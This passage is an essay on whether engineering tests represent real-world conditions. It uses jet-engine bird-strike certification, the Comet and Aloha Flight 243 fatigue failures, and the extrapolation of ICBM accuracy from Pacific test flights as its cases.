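If *u* is 780 knots and *β* is 64°, the blow is heaviest when the bird travels at about 190 knots, and it is about 10% lighter at 250 knots than at 200. If *β* is 55°, the blow is about 7% heavier at 250 knots than at 200. So a nine-degree difference in blade angle can change which test is more severe, even if the formula captures what breaks the blade.

Firing birds into a jet engine may not show what a bird strike would do in flight. In the FAA's *Task 17* (1999), a working group of regulators and manufacturers warned that a faster or heavier bird could move the critical stress from the blade's leading edge to its root. On some fans, a blade might twist and hit the one behind it. Some members wanted higher test speeds immediately, while others thought 200 knots was fine. The group recommended keeping 200 knots, but letting a manufacturer use another speed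 if it could show that the other speed tested its design more strictly.

The FAA also had some evidence from service. An early generation of large engines had passed the medium-bird test at 250 knots, yet lighter birds than those in the test still broke their blades. The next generation passed at about 160 to 180 knots and did much better in service, though some blades still broke. A faster test had not guaranteed a tougher engine, but the slower speed may not be the reason for the improvement, since the engines had changed too.

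The pilots' association called the FAA's view of speed an unproven assumption, and Downer concludes that both sides ultimately rely on assumptions that are "untested (and untestable)". "Untestable" is too strong. A manufacturer could fire birds at both speeds into identical fans and compare the damage, although this would be expensive and would settle the matter only for that design.

The Air Line Pilots Association argues in a position paper on wildlife that flying fast at low altitude makes bird strikes more frequent and more severe. The FAA's reasoning supports this claim for fixed parts of an aircraft, so the two sides disagree more about how speed affects fan blades than about speed in general.

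### Flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, left LaGuardia Airport and hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), which draws on the NTSB's accident report, states that at least two birds entered each engine. They badly damaged both engines' cores, the smaller compressor blades and other parts behind the fan, and both engines lost all thrust. The pilots ditched in the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

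Canada geese weigh about 8 pounds on average. The A320's engines, a model of the CFM56, predated the 2000 rule, and the older standard required an engine to keep running only after swallowing birds of up to 1.5 pounds. After a single 4-pound bird, it only had to shut down safely. Even today, an engine of that size has to keep running only after birds of up to 2.5 pounds, because the test for large flocking birds applies to engines with bigger inlets. The test had never covered several geese at once, so the accident did not contradict it. Eschenfelder (2000), a pilot of the same association, had warned about this gap in *Jet Engine Certification Standards*, pointing out that no engine in the world was certified to keep operating after swallowing one large bird.

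The accident exposed a mistake in the test for smaller birds. Testers had been aiming one of these birds at the core with the engine at full takeoff power, which seemed the harshest setting. The FAA now explains that full fan speed made the test harder on the fan blades but easier on the core. A fan flings a bird outward, away from the core, and does so more effectively when the fan spins faster and the bird arrives more slowly. Flight 1549's fans were turning at about 82% of full speed.

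The NTSB recommended running the small and medium bird tests at the lowest fan speed expected in a climb. It also asked the FAA to consider extending the large flocking bird test to smaller engines and adding a requirement for the core. A few years earlier, in comments on the large flocking bird test, the NTSB had asked for full thrust because that might be more severe. The low-speed and full-thrust requests could both be right, since fan blades and cores fail in different ways.

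In 2023 the FAA adopted the core test, with a 2.5-pound bird at 261 knots and a slower fan. It didn't extend the other test, with a 4-pound bird at 200 knots, to smaller engines because its advisers had found that the core test involved a similar amount of energy. The birds carry about 10,400 joules in the core test and 9,800 in the other. But an 8-pound goose at Flight 1549's speed carries about 27,700, so an engine that passes the core test might still fail if it hit the same flock.

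### The reply from service

Downer himself notes that aircraft routinely swallow birds without harm. For 2000 to January 2009, the Aerospace Industries Association counted about 11,300 cases in over 250 million flights, roughly one in every 22,000. The true number is higher because crews often miss harmless strikes. But according to the FAA, engines in an earlier set of records lost significant power about half the time when they swallowed a single bird of more than 2.5 pounds.

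Those engines usually failed safely, however. Among medium and large engines that took in birds of more than 4 pounds, some as heavy as 15, only about one case in 120 ended in an unsafe shutdown. The FAA credits a different test, which uses no birds and requires the engine to contain a broken fan blade, and that test may explain much of the engines' good record with large birds.

The Aerospace Industries Association also found that engines certified to current standards lose power much less often than older ones. This is the best evidence that the bird tests are useful. But the newer engines also tend to have wider, thicker blades, which manufacturers adopted partly to save fuel, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the blades.

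A certification test can be useful without predicting every strike. The FAA describes its rule as a minimum standard, and every manufacturer has to meet it, so regulators can reject a weak design even if a chicken doesn't represent a gull well. That answers many of the complaints about species and flocks. But a minimum standard can measure the wrong thing. European regulators objected to the 1998 proposal because an engine could pass by running after 2.5-pound birds and shutting down safely after an 8-pound one, without anyone knowing what a 4-pound bird would do to it. Flocks of 4-pound birds exist, and one new engine had already passed this way. The FAA replied that harsher tests could only produce more capable engines. Nine years later it added the large flocking bird test, which uses birds of 4 to 5.5 pounds.

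A clean service record also doesn't always show that an engine can withstand birds. GE asked the FAA to exempt the largest engines from the core test because there were no reports of them losing power from a bird in the core between 1999 and 2009. The FAA refused, partly because aircraft with these engines had made fewer than 2 million flights a year, compared with 12 to 20 million for engines of Flight 1549's size. If such a failure happens on average once in 20 million flights, there is at least a 37% chance of seeing none in a decade with fewer than 20 million flights.

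## Why did aircraft that passed fatigue tests break apart in flight?

Engineers can stage a bird strike at full scale because it is over in an instant, but metal fatigue can take years to develop. To test for fatigue, they have to compress an aircraft's working life into weeks or months and decide which parts of that life to leave out.

Fatigue is the weakening of a material by repeated loading. A metal part that can hold a heavy steady load may crack under a much lighter one applied thousands of times. The higher the stress (the force on each unit of area), the fewer repetitions it takes. Steel can withstand small enough repeated loads indefinitely, but aluminum alloys generally can't. An airliner's cabin goes through one repetition, called a pressurization cycle, on almost every flight. The air inside pushes outward on the skin as the aircraft climbs, and the push fades as it descends.

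### The Comet

The British company de Havilland built the Comet, which in May 1952 became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference across its skin was about 50% greater than usual. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. On April 8, another crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

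The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how de Havilland had tested the cabin by building two sections of it and raising the pressure in them to twice the working level. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

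In 1952, engineers began to think that cabins might need a separate fatigue test, so De Havilland repeatedly pressurized the front section it had already used for the strength tests. In September 1953, after 18,000 cycles, a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The margin looked ample, because the company was aiming for a life of about 10,000 flights and no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights by that summer.

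| Cabin | Pressurization cycles |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | 18,000 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |
| Complete Comet in a water tank, 1954 | 3,060 |

The 18,000-cycle test also misled people after the first crash. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee looked for possible causes. It considered fatigue in the wings but had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. De Havilland's designers still thought their test had removed any doubt about that structure. The committee judged fire the most likely cause. After many modifications, Comets began carrying passengers again on March 23, sixteen days before the Naples crash.

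The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research center, then put a complete Comet into a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. It used water because water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split when it failed instead of exploding like a 500-pound bomb and destroying the evidence, as it would have if filled with air. This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, its cabin burst, starting at the corner of a window.

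The tank test also left out some conditions of flight. The engineers flexed the wings to represent gusts, but they did not reproduce engine vibration, irregular airflow, or the loads of takeoff and landing. They could not measure how much these would have mattered, but they knew that all of them add to fatigue, so the cabin would have failed sooner in service. Percy Walker, who led the structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the test might equal about 2,500 in practice. Testers can still draw a useful conclusion from an incomplete test if they know whether the omissions raise or lower the result.

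Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced that fatigue had caused the crashes. If Comet cabins lasted 3,000 flights on average, he thought it improbable that two would fail at around 1,000. But nobody could tell from one test whether the cabin in the tank was typical. Experience suggested that, at high stress, the strongest of a group of supposedly identical structures might last at least nine times as long as the weakest. The lives of the three complete cabins differed by a factor of about 3.4, well within that range. But De Havilland's test section had lasted 20 times as long as the Naples aircraft, so something other than chance had probably lengthened its life.

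### How the strength tests spoiled the fatigue test

The court thought the earlier strength tests were at least part of the reason. De Havilland had twice pressurized the section to double its working pressure, and had overloaded it less severely another twenty or thirty times. No Comet in the table had undergone anything like that. The one in the tank had never gone above one and a third times its working pressure.

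After the tank failure, engineers attached gauges near the window corners. They used the readings to estimate a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin at working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches and missed the peak. The company doubted the new estimate because it implied a stress of 86,000 at double the pressure. The test section had survived that pressure, although the alloy broke at about 65,000.

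It survived because metal stretches. Aluminum springs back from a moderate load, but above a certain stress it stretches permanently. The effect can be seen in a simplified calculation, which is not the court's own. Suppose the permanent stretching starts at 60,000. At double pressure, the metal at the corner stretches and carries only 60,000, while the less stressed metal around it takes up the rest. When the pressure falls, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched corner. The stress there drops by the full 86,000, which leaves it in compression. The next time the cabin reaches its working pressure, the stress at the corner is

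60,000 − 86,000 + 43,000 = 17,000

The peak stress at the corner is now 17,000 instead of 43,000. The stress still swings by 43,000 in each cycle, but over half of that swing only relieves the compression, and metal lasts much longer under such a load. At one and a third times the working pressure, the same calculation gives a peak of about 57,000, which is too low to stretch the corner permanently, so on these figures the Comet in the tank would have gained no protection.

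So the overloads had toughened the section at the points where airliners in service cracked, mainly by lowering the stress there. The court thought this certainly explained part of the difference, though it had no direct proof. The section also had fewer windows than a complete cabin, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end, close to the windows that mattered. The court's technical advisers could not say whether the bulkhead made the section stronger or weaker.

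Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, had known that overloading might prolong the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left such a large margin that it didn't matter. Like the Army's project manager with the M16's new powder, he knew about the problem but misjudged its importance. The court considered Harper's conclusion reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. It advised that manufacturers would probably have to test two complete cabins in future, one under steady loads and the other under repeated ones.

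### The story about square windows

According to a popular version of the story, the Comets crashed because they had square windows, whose corners concentrated the stress. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, repeats it, adding that aircraft have had oval windows ever since. (He also implies that flights stopped only after the second crash, although BOAC had stopped them after the first and then resumed.)

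The inquiry traced the Elba crash to a different part of the cabin. In August 1954 an Italian fishing boat recovered a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows that covered radio aerials. Investigators established that the cabin had first split in this piece, and they found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near a corner of the rear window. The court thought the break had probably started at that hole, but was not certain. It blamed the high stress around windows and other openings in general, and said that small features such as bolt holes raised this stress further.

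The popular version is still partly right. The Comet tested in the tank failed at the corner of a cabin window. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports fatigue tests on another Comet cabin, mainly of cracks in the same kind of place. But the window where the Elba aircraft came apart was not a passenger window. There was almost no wreckage to examine from the Naples aircraft, and the minister told Parliament only that the cause was possibly the same (Hansard, 1955).

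### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

By 1988, engineers knew far more about fatigue. On April 28 of that year, a Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu with 95 people aboard when about 18 feet of skin and structure tore away from the front of the cabin at 24,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

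Downer recounts that Boeing had tested the 737 for fatigue by pressurizing and depressurizing half of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in the design's intended life, and had found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft failed after 89,680 flights, about 60% of the number of cycles in the test.

As a second line of defense, Boeing divided the skin into ten-inch squares with strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn aside, so that the skin would flap open around one square and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, Boeing's estimate of the worst damage that a broken engine blade could do. To check this, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage. The holes stayed under 40 inches and the skin flapped as planned, but this test began with a single large cut in sound metal.

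The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains why the metal on the Aloha aircraft was unsound. On early 737s, each panel of skin overlapped the next by about three inches. Three rows of rivets held the joint together, but Boeing intended a layer of glue to carry the load. Workers had to keep this glue as cold as dry ice until shortly before they used it. If moisture condensed in the joint, or the glue set too early, the panels bonded poorly or not at all. Water could then seep in, corrode the metal and loosen more of the bond. As the glue failed, the rivets took over the load. The recess for each rivet head went all the way through the upper skin and left a knife-like edge, where the stress was especially high.

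Boeing's fatigue test could not have revealed this. Its engineers assumed that the number of cycles determined fatigue, and tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flawed bonds and flew in warm, salty air. Boeing later tested an old fuselage, but Downer says it too had good bonds and had not flown in Hawaii.

### How small cracks became a large one

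Engineers already knew that tiny cracks could form around several rivets at once. They did not consider this especially dangerous, because they believed no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. That may be true of a single crack growing through sound metal, but neighboring cracks can join.

Suppose a joint has rivet holes 0.2 inches wide with centers an inch apart, leaving 0.8 inches of metal between neighboring holes. If a 0.2-inch crack grows from each side of every hole, 0.4 inches of that metal remain, half the original amount. An inspector who measured the damage at any one hole would find just 0.6 inches from crack tip to crack tip.

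When the metal left between two cracks breaks, its load passes to the next section, which is already weak and may break too. If this continues along 41 holes, the longest crack grows from 0.6 inches to 40.6 inches almost at once. The tear straps offer little protection, because the metal on the far side of each strap has cracked as well. Some straps on 737s were also coming unglued, which people had been reporting since 1974.

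Neither test showed how skin would tear along a joint that had aged badly. The fatigue test covered only how sound joints aged, and the blade test covered only how sound skin tore.

### Epistemic and normal accidents

Downer calls Flight 243 an "epistemic accident," an accident that happens because a belief about a technology proves false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. He developed the idea in *737-Cabriolet* (2011) and offers it as an addition to the "normal accident" that the sociologist Charles Perrow described in 1984.

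In a normal accident, several small faults combine in a way that nobody could have anticipated. Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Downer's summary, moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. Backup valves that should have been open were closed, a tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators, and another valve stuck while its indicator light gave a false reading. Valves often stick and lights often fail, so none of these faults was surprising by itself.

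Such accidents can be likely as a group even if each is extremely improbable. If a plant has a billion possible combinations of faults, each independent and with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one will happen that year is about 63%. The chance of any particular combination, such as the one that happened last year, is still one in a billion.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
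|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unlucky combination of small faults | A false belief that seemed well founded |
| Most likely in | Complex systems that leave little time to step in | Highly innovative designs |
| Same accident again? | Very unlikely | Likely, until someone corrects the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little that is new about the parts | That some of their theory was wrong |

The Comet fits the description of an epistemic accident well. Its design was innovative and every cabin had the same weakness, so a second aircraft failed within three months, probably for the same reason. Downer expects that another 737 of similar age would soon have failed if the Aloha aircraft hadn't. Because aircraft of the same design can share a weakness, investigating an epistemic accident can make the rest of a fleet safer.

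In his 2019 essay, Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist because some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain. This doesn't quite follow, because people might have had reason at the time to question every false belief that has caused an accident. The conclusion is very plausible, but it depends on finding real cases.

Downer also calls these accidents unavoidable. This is reasonable if it means that engineers will never prevent them all, since they will always hold some false beliefs. But any particular accident may still have been avoidable. De Havilland, for example, could have built a fresh section for its fatigue test.

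### Could anyone have foreseen Flight 243?

Downer says that the Aloha accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable. The NTSB said the probable cause was the airline's failure to detect the loose bonds and fatigue damage. It also criticized the FAA and the lack of a complete repair for a joint that had given trouble for years. The FAA's account includes many warnings.

Reports of corrosion in the joints began in 1970. Boeing redesigned the joint in 1972 and told airlines to inspect the older ones for corrosion. In 1974 it asked them to look for fatigue cracks too, before anyone had seen one in service. By 1987 cracks had appeared on several aircraft, and Boeing issued an alert that covered twelve joints. The FAA required inspection of only two of them, partly because its statistics suggested that those were the most likely to crack, and partly because of the work involved. The Aloha aircraft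 came apart at one of the other ten. Other 737s had already cracked at the matching joint on the opposite side.

Aloha's inspection schedule did not suit the way it flew its aircraft. The airline scheduled a major check every 15,000 flying hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended. But its flights averaged 24 minutes, and its aircraft went through pressurization cycles about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. Measured in cycles, Aloha's interval was equivalent to about 30,000 hours of flying at the rate Boeing had assumed. The airline also split each check into 52 packages and did parts of them overnight, with the aircraft due to fly the next day.

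After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets and flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet, and the airline scrapped two more aircraft. At one of the two joints the FAA had told Aloha to inspect, they found cracks that a proper inspection would have detected. A passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded, but she didn't mention it to the crew.

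Downer replies that warnings look clear only in hindsight, and that mechanics could look directly at these without knowing what they meant. He notes that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that Aloha protested that it had complied with the FAA's orders and its maintenance was not unusual. His warning about hindsight is fair, since any airline's records might look bad after a crash. But Boeing had evaluated Aloha's maintenance before the accident and reported the "deteriorated condition" of its most heavily used 737s. In its alert, Boeing had also told airlines where to look.

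Downer's claim about the tear straps is better supported. When regulators drew up a special inspection program for older aircraft, they left out this part of the skin because they expected any rupture there to flap open safely and be obvious. The FAA says that several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm this. This false belief removed one of the best chances of finding the cracks. The one earlier sign that a 737's fuselage could fail catastrophically came in 1981, when another 737-200 broke up over Taiwan, probably because of extensive corrosion. But that damage was in the lower fuselage, so the accident did not directly test the belief about cracks linking up along a joint.

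People could therefore have foreseen that the joint would crack, though apparently not that the cracks would take off the roof. Even so, thorough inspection and repair of all the joints in Boeing's alert would very probably have prevented the accident. Flight 243 was thus only partly an epistemic accident. The Comet is a better example, because the regulator and experts generally shared de Havilland's false belief. But even there, resuming flights after the Elba crash was a known gamble, since the government's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found the cause.

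Whether a belief was well founded also depends on when it was held. Downer concedes this about the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami overwhelmed the flood defenses in 2011. The plant's designers had relied on the best earthquake science of their time, but its operators arguably had better science available before the disaster. Similarly, Boeing's trust in its joints and tear straps was easier to defend in the 1960s than in 1987.

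The NTSB recommended fatigue tests on complete aircraft structures for at least two planned lifetimes. Boeing's half-fuselage had already passed a test of that length, so more cycles alone would not have corrected the mistake. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to use the results to find places where many small cracks might form. The FAA later ordered airlines to replace parts of the old joints and run corrosion-control programs. Those programs help keep aircraft in service closer to the condition of the fuselage Boeing tested.

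## How could anyone know the accuracy of a missile that had never flown its wartime route?

Airlines eventually exposed the weaknesses of the Comet and the 737 by flying them, but nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile from a silo in the United States to the Soviet Union. The U.S. Air Force tests its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by firing them west from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war with the Soviet Union, they would have flown north over the Arctic. Any figure for their wartime accuracy was therefore extrapolated from tests on a different route.

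In *From Kwajalein to Armageddon* (1989) and *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie studied how people came to believe or doubt figures for missile accuracy. Accuracy hardly matters for destroying a city, but it matters for destroying missiles in underground concrete silos, where the United States and the Soviet Union each kept many of theirs. Bunn and Tsipis, in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983), estimated that a half-megaton warhead would have to explode within about 300 meters of an American silo to destroy the missile inside. Whether either side could disarm the other in a surprise attack depended partly on whether its warheads would land that close.

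### How the test differed from a war

Such a missile can steer only during the first few minutes of its half-hour flight, while its rockets fire. Gyroscopes and accelerometers on board sense its motion, and a computer corrects its course. The missile then releases one or more reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, which fall freely to their targets. In a 1980 article in The New York Review of Books, the journalists Andrew and Alexander Cockburn compared the required accuracy to landing an artillery shell within a yard of a target thirty miles away, with no practice shots.

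Critics named five main differences between the tests and a war.

| Condition | Test | War |
|---|---|---|
| Route | West over the Pacific | North over the Arctic |
| Weather at reentry | Usually calm | Whatever lay over the target |
| Launch site | Test silo, after a move to California | The missile's own silo |
| Number of missiles | One or a few | Hundreds |
| Payload | Instruments | Live nuclear warheads |

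The route matters because gravity varies from place to place and accelerometers cannot measure it. (An accelerometer in a freely falling elevator reads zero.) Engineers therefore have to give the missile's computer a model of gravity along the way. In a simplified example, suppose the model leaves out a sideways pull of one hundred-thousandth of normal gravity during five minutes of powered flight. Without any correction, the missile would then be drifting sideways at about 3 centimeters per second, which would move the point of impact by a few tens of meters over the next 25 minutes. Missiles from neighboring silos would share most of this error.

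Weather also affects accuracy at the end of the flight, when the reentry vehicle enters the atmosphere at about 7 kilometers per second. Winds push it aside, unexpectedly dense air slows it too soon, and rain or snow can wear away its nose cone. The Cockburns cite an estimate that a jet stream of 180 knots would move a vehicle 1,065 feet (about 325 meters). That is enough to save a silo, but an attacker with a good forecast could correct for some of this drift.

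The Air Force tried to make its test missiles typical. According to Bunn and Tsipis, it picked each one at random, checked that the crew could bring it to alert in its own silo, and moved it to Vandenberg, where a randomly chosen crew fired it. If technicians replaced a drifting gyroscope during the move, the test would miss an error that pointed other missiles in slightly the wrong direction. Upkeep was a real concern. The Cockburns quote a former Air Force official who said that the Minuteman program's director admitted at a January 1967 meeting that guidance failures had put about 40% of the new Minuteman II missiles out of action.

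In a large attack, the first explosions would fill the air with dust and violent winds. Later vehicles flying through this dust could lose part of their nose cones and veer off course, or burn up. Planners call this "fratricide," and nobody has tested it.

Of the differences between test and wartime flights, the absence of a live warhead probably matters least to where a missile lands. The instruments that replace the warhead could distribute weight differently and change how the vehicle flies, but engineers can try to match the distribution. The strength of the explosion is more doubtful. One new Minuteman warhead was considerably weaker than predicted in its first three tests, and a weaker warhead has to land closer to a silo to destroy it.

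### Scatter and bias

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle within which half of the warheads fall. Bunn and Tsipis center this circle on the average point of impact, while the Cockburns center it on the target. The average point of impact may be some distance from the target, and this distance is called the bias. If CEP measures only the scatter around the average, a missile can have a small CEP and still miss almost every time.

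Suppose the scatter is equal in all directions and follows a bell curve. With no bias, the chance of landing within a distance *R* of the target is 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²). The first row below uses Bunn and Tsipis's figures for the Soviet SS-19 missile, and the other rows are invented.

| CEP | Bias | Chance of landing within 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m | None | 63% |
| 100 m | None | 99.8% |
| 100 m | 400 m | About 10% |
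| 50 m | 400 m | Under 1% |

A missile with a CEP of 100 meters and a bias of 400 meters does much worse than an unbiased one with a CEP of 250 meters. Halving the biased missile's scatter makes it even worse, because its warheads then cluster more tightly around the wrong place.

Bunn and Tsipis say that a bias under about 100 meters has essentially no effect, and for the missile in the first row it would lower the chance only from 63% to about 59%. But they thought a much larger bias was possible. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, errors that vary randomly between warheads tend to average out because there are 2,000 independent trials, whereas an error that all the warheads share has only one.

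### Goldwater and the bombers

The public argument began in January 1964, when Senator Barry Goldwater, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, questioned whether American long-range missiles were dependable. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara rebuked him. Senator John Stennis ordered the staff of his Senate subcommittee to review the evidence, but warned that much of it was too sensitive to publish (*News Release by Senator John Stennis*, 1964).

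The results of test firings were public. Time's *The Missile Gap* (1964) counted 137 successes in 199 firings of the Atlas missile, and 45 in 65 for the newer Minuteman, which also had eleven partial successes. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, replied that he could aim up to six missiles at one target and send bombers afterward. He was certain that 90% of the targets would be hit.

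Power's plan dealt well with random failures. If each missile works 70% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand. But six missiles of the same type from the same base might share a bias and all miss a silo on the same side. Using different missile types and bases, along with bombers, would reduce that risk.

Goldwater told reporters that July that the issue was not "theoretical accuracy" but that no advanced ICBM had gone through a full test under simulated battle conditions, according to the Alton Evening Telegraph. Power had conceded much of this, saying that nobody had tested the Minuteman "all the way through from stockpile to detonation." McNamara answered in August that American strategic forces were sufficient and would remain so, according to Realtime1960s' *Robert McNamara Q&A on National Defense*. That assurance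 covered the whole force, including the bombers, and did not address the missing test.

Goldwater also had a rival technology to defend, the manned bomber. Realtime1960s' *Goldwater Hits McNamara in Detroit* describes him arguing to keep bombers while expressing doubts about missiles.

### One live warhead

By then the United States had tested one long-range missile from launch to nuclear explosion. On May 6, 1962, the submarine USS *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile from underwater in the Pacific (Perriman, *Frigate Bird*, 2021). Its warhead flew about 1,020 nautical miles toward Christmas Island and exploded in the air. Other rockets carried nuclear warheads in that year's tests, but none flew as a long-range missile would in a war.

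The test showed that a crew could launch a Polaris and that its warhead could survive the flight and explode. One success could not establish how often the missile would work, since a missile that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test.

The test showed even less about accuracy. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic* gives the accuracy as about 2,200 yards, but nobody can separate scatter from bias with one shot. The warhead also flew over a tropical ocean, only about a fifth as far as an ICBM might in a war, and came from a submarine, whose exact position was harder to determine than a silo's.

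### The bias controversy

By 1980, the argument had shifted to whether Soviet missiles could destroy most of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in their silos. The government used this threat to justify building a new missile, the MX, at an official cost of $34 billion. The Cockburns replied that, because of bias, neither side could predict such accuracy with any certainty.

Their main witness was Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the Defense Department. He explained that engineers adjust a missile's instruments until its test shots land in the right area, but that the bias changes when they fire over a slightly different range. He said nobody had ever calculated that change beforehand. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, had told senators in secret testimony in 1974 that the Pacific flights were not much help in determining accuracy against the Soviet Union. He said the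 American ability to hit silos "goes to the dogs very quickly" with any loss of accuracy in practice. Anderson (1981) raised the possibility of inaccurate missiles again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The defenders replied that satellites had mapped the earth's gravity, so engineers could calculate its pull along a route they had never used and check their calculations on other test routes. During each test, onboard instruments monitored the guidance system and the rocket's thrust, while radars and telescopes tracked the flight. Analysts then spent months on the data, which could let them trace part of a miss to its source instead of just adjusting the aim. Colonel Alan MacLaren of the Air Force told the Cockburns that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right."

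Bunn and Tsipis were skeptical but accepted part of this. They thought peacetime testing could remove the most significant biases in the guidance system itself, and that the remaining bias would come mainly from gravity along the route and weather over the target.

Firing a missile over a new route could have helped settle the disagreement about gravity, if engineers had first predicted where it would land. A correct prediction would have been a severe test of the gravity model in Mayo's sense, because a poor model would probably have failed it. Garwin's statement implies that such predictions had not succeeded, while MacLaren said that the Air Force understood these factors well enough. The detailed results were secret, so the public could not tell who was right. Even a successful prediction would not have shown how bad weather and massed launches would affect accuracy.

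Some of the doubts did not depend on bias. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that an attack with two Soviet warheads on each Minuteman silo would destroy 72% of the silos. They then allowed separately for slightly worse accuracy, worse reliability, weaker explosions, harder silos and fratricide. Each change alone lowered the result by four to seven points. Together, still assuming no significant bias, they lowered it to 45%.

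Whether 45% is reassuring depends on whether a country fears an attack or is considering one. A defender has reason to assume that the enemy's missiles work well, while an attacker has reason to assume that its own may not. The Pentagon could therefore prudently worry about Soviet accuracy even if Soviet leaders could not safely rely on it. The error was to treat the defender's cautious assumption as a forecast of what an attacker could count on.

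Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that the two camps also disagreed about what would follow a successful Soviet attack on the silos. Paul Nitze, a former defense official, thought the United States would be afraid to strike back. Garwin and others said that no leader could count on that. Better accuracy figures would not have resolved this disagreement.

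### The certainty trough

MacKenzie suggested that doubt follows a pattern he called the certainty trough. He plotted doubt against distance from the work that produces the knowledge. The people who build guidance systems and analyze tests have considerable doubts because they know how many judgments lie behind each figure. Doubt is lowest among people who are committed to the missile and use the figures without producing them, such as officers and program managers. It is highest among those who oppose the missile or favor a rival technology.

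MacLaren and Goldwater fit this pattern well. Power and Schlesinger are harder to place, because both expressed doubts even though one commanded the missiles and the other ran the whole department. Power might count as a bomber general, but if people can be moved along the graph after they have spoken, no opinion could count against it. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, makes the related objection that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with politics, including which branch of the military people serve in and whether they are running for president.

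The evidence beyond missiles is mixed. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) says that several pieces of research suggest the pattern, but he presents his graph as schematic rather than measured. Harry Collins had already described the first half of the pattern in his work on physicists as "distance lends enchantment." But the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported in 2005 that climate modelers were sometimes less able to see their models' shortcomings than some of the scientists who used the models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users.

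Engineering accidents also give mixed evidence. Before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had doubts and their managers overruled them, as MacKenzie would expect. But the Comet's designers trusted the fatigue test they had run themselves. A safer conclusion is that people who use a figure often don't hear about its makers' doubts. To test the whole curve, researchers would have to decide where people belong on it before asking what they believe.

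### Accepting a test and hitting a target

The title *Inventing Accuracy* could suggest that missile accuracy is only a matter of opinion. It helps to separate three claims.

The missile case is good evidence that social factors help determine whether people accept a test. Land-based missiles were more accurate than submarine missiles, and the Cockburns argue that the Air Force promoted accuracy partly to protect its role against the Navy. Opponents also made use of doubts about accuracy. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's observation that people used the same uncertainty to argue for bombers, canceling the MX, radio guidance and larger warheads.

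The second claim is that institutions influence how accurate missiles become. MacKenzie argues that accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technical progress. This is also plausible, since a military service that wants to destroy silos will pay for better gyroscopes and gravity surveys. But here institutions affect accuracy by changing the missile's hardware and software.

The third claim, that agreement makes a missile accurate, does not follow from either of the others. If the Air Force had fired a Minuteman over the Arctic, where it landed would have depended on the guidance system, gravity and the weather, regardless of what anyone in Washington believed. MacKenzie accepts this, and Loukissas quotes him as saying that the material world "cannot simply be shaped at will." But Loukissas also complains that MacKenzie gives readers no way to choose between competing accounts of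 the facts.

Readers can assess a claim about a missile's accuracy by asking whether engineers predicted the bias on a new route, how large an error each omitted condition could cause, and whether that error would matter for a given target. The Air Force had reasons to overstate its missiles' accuracy, and Goldwater had reasons to understate their reliability. Such interests are a good reason to have outsiders check a claim, but they are not evidence that it is wrong.

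## If relevance cannot be proved, why does most engineering work?

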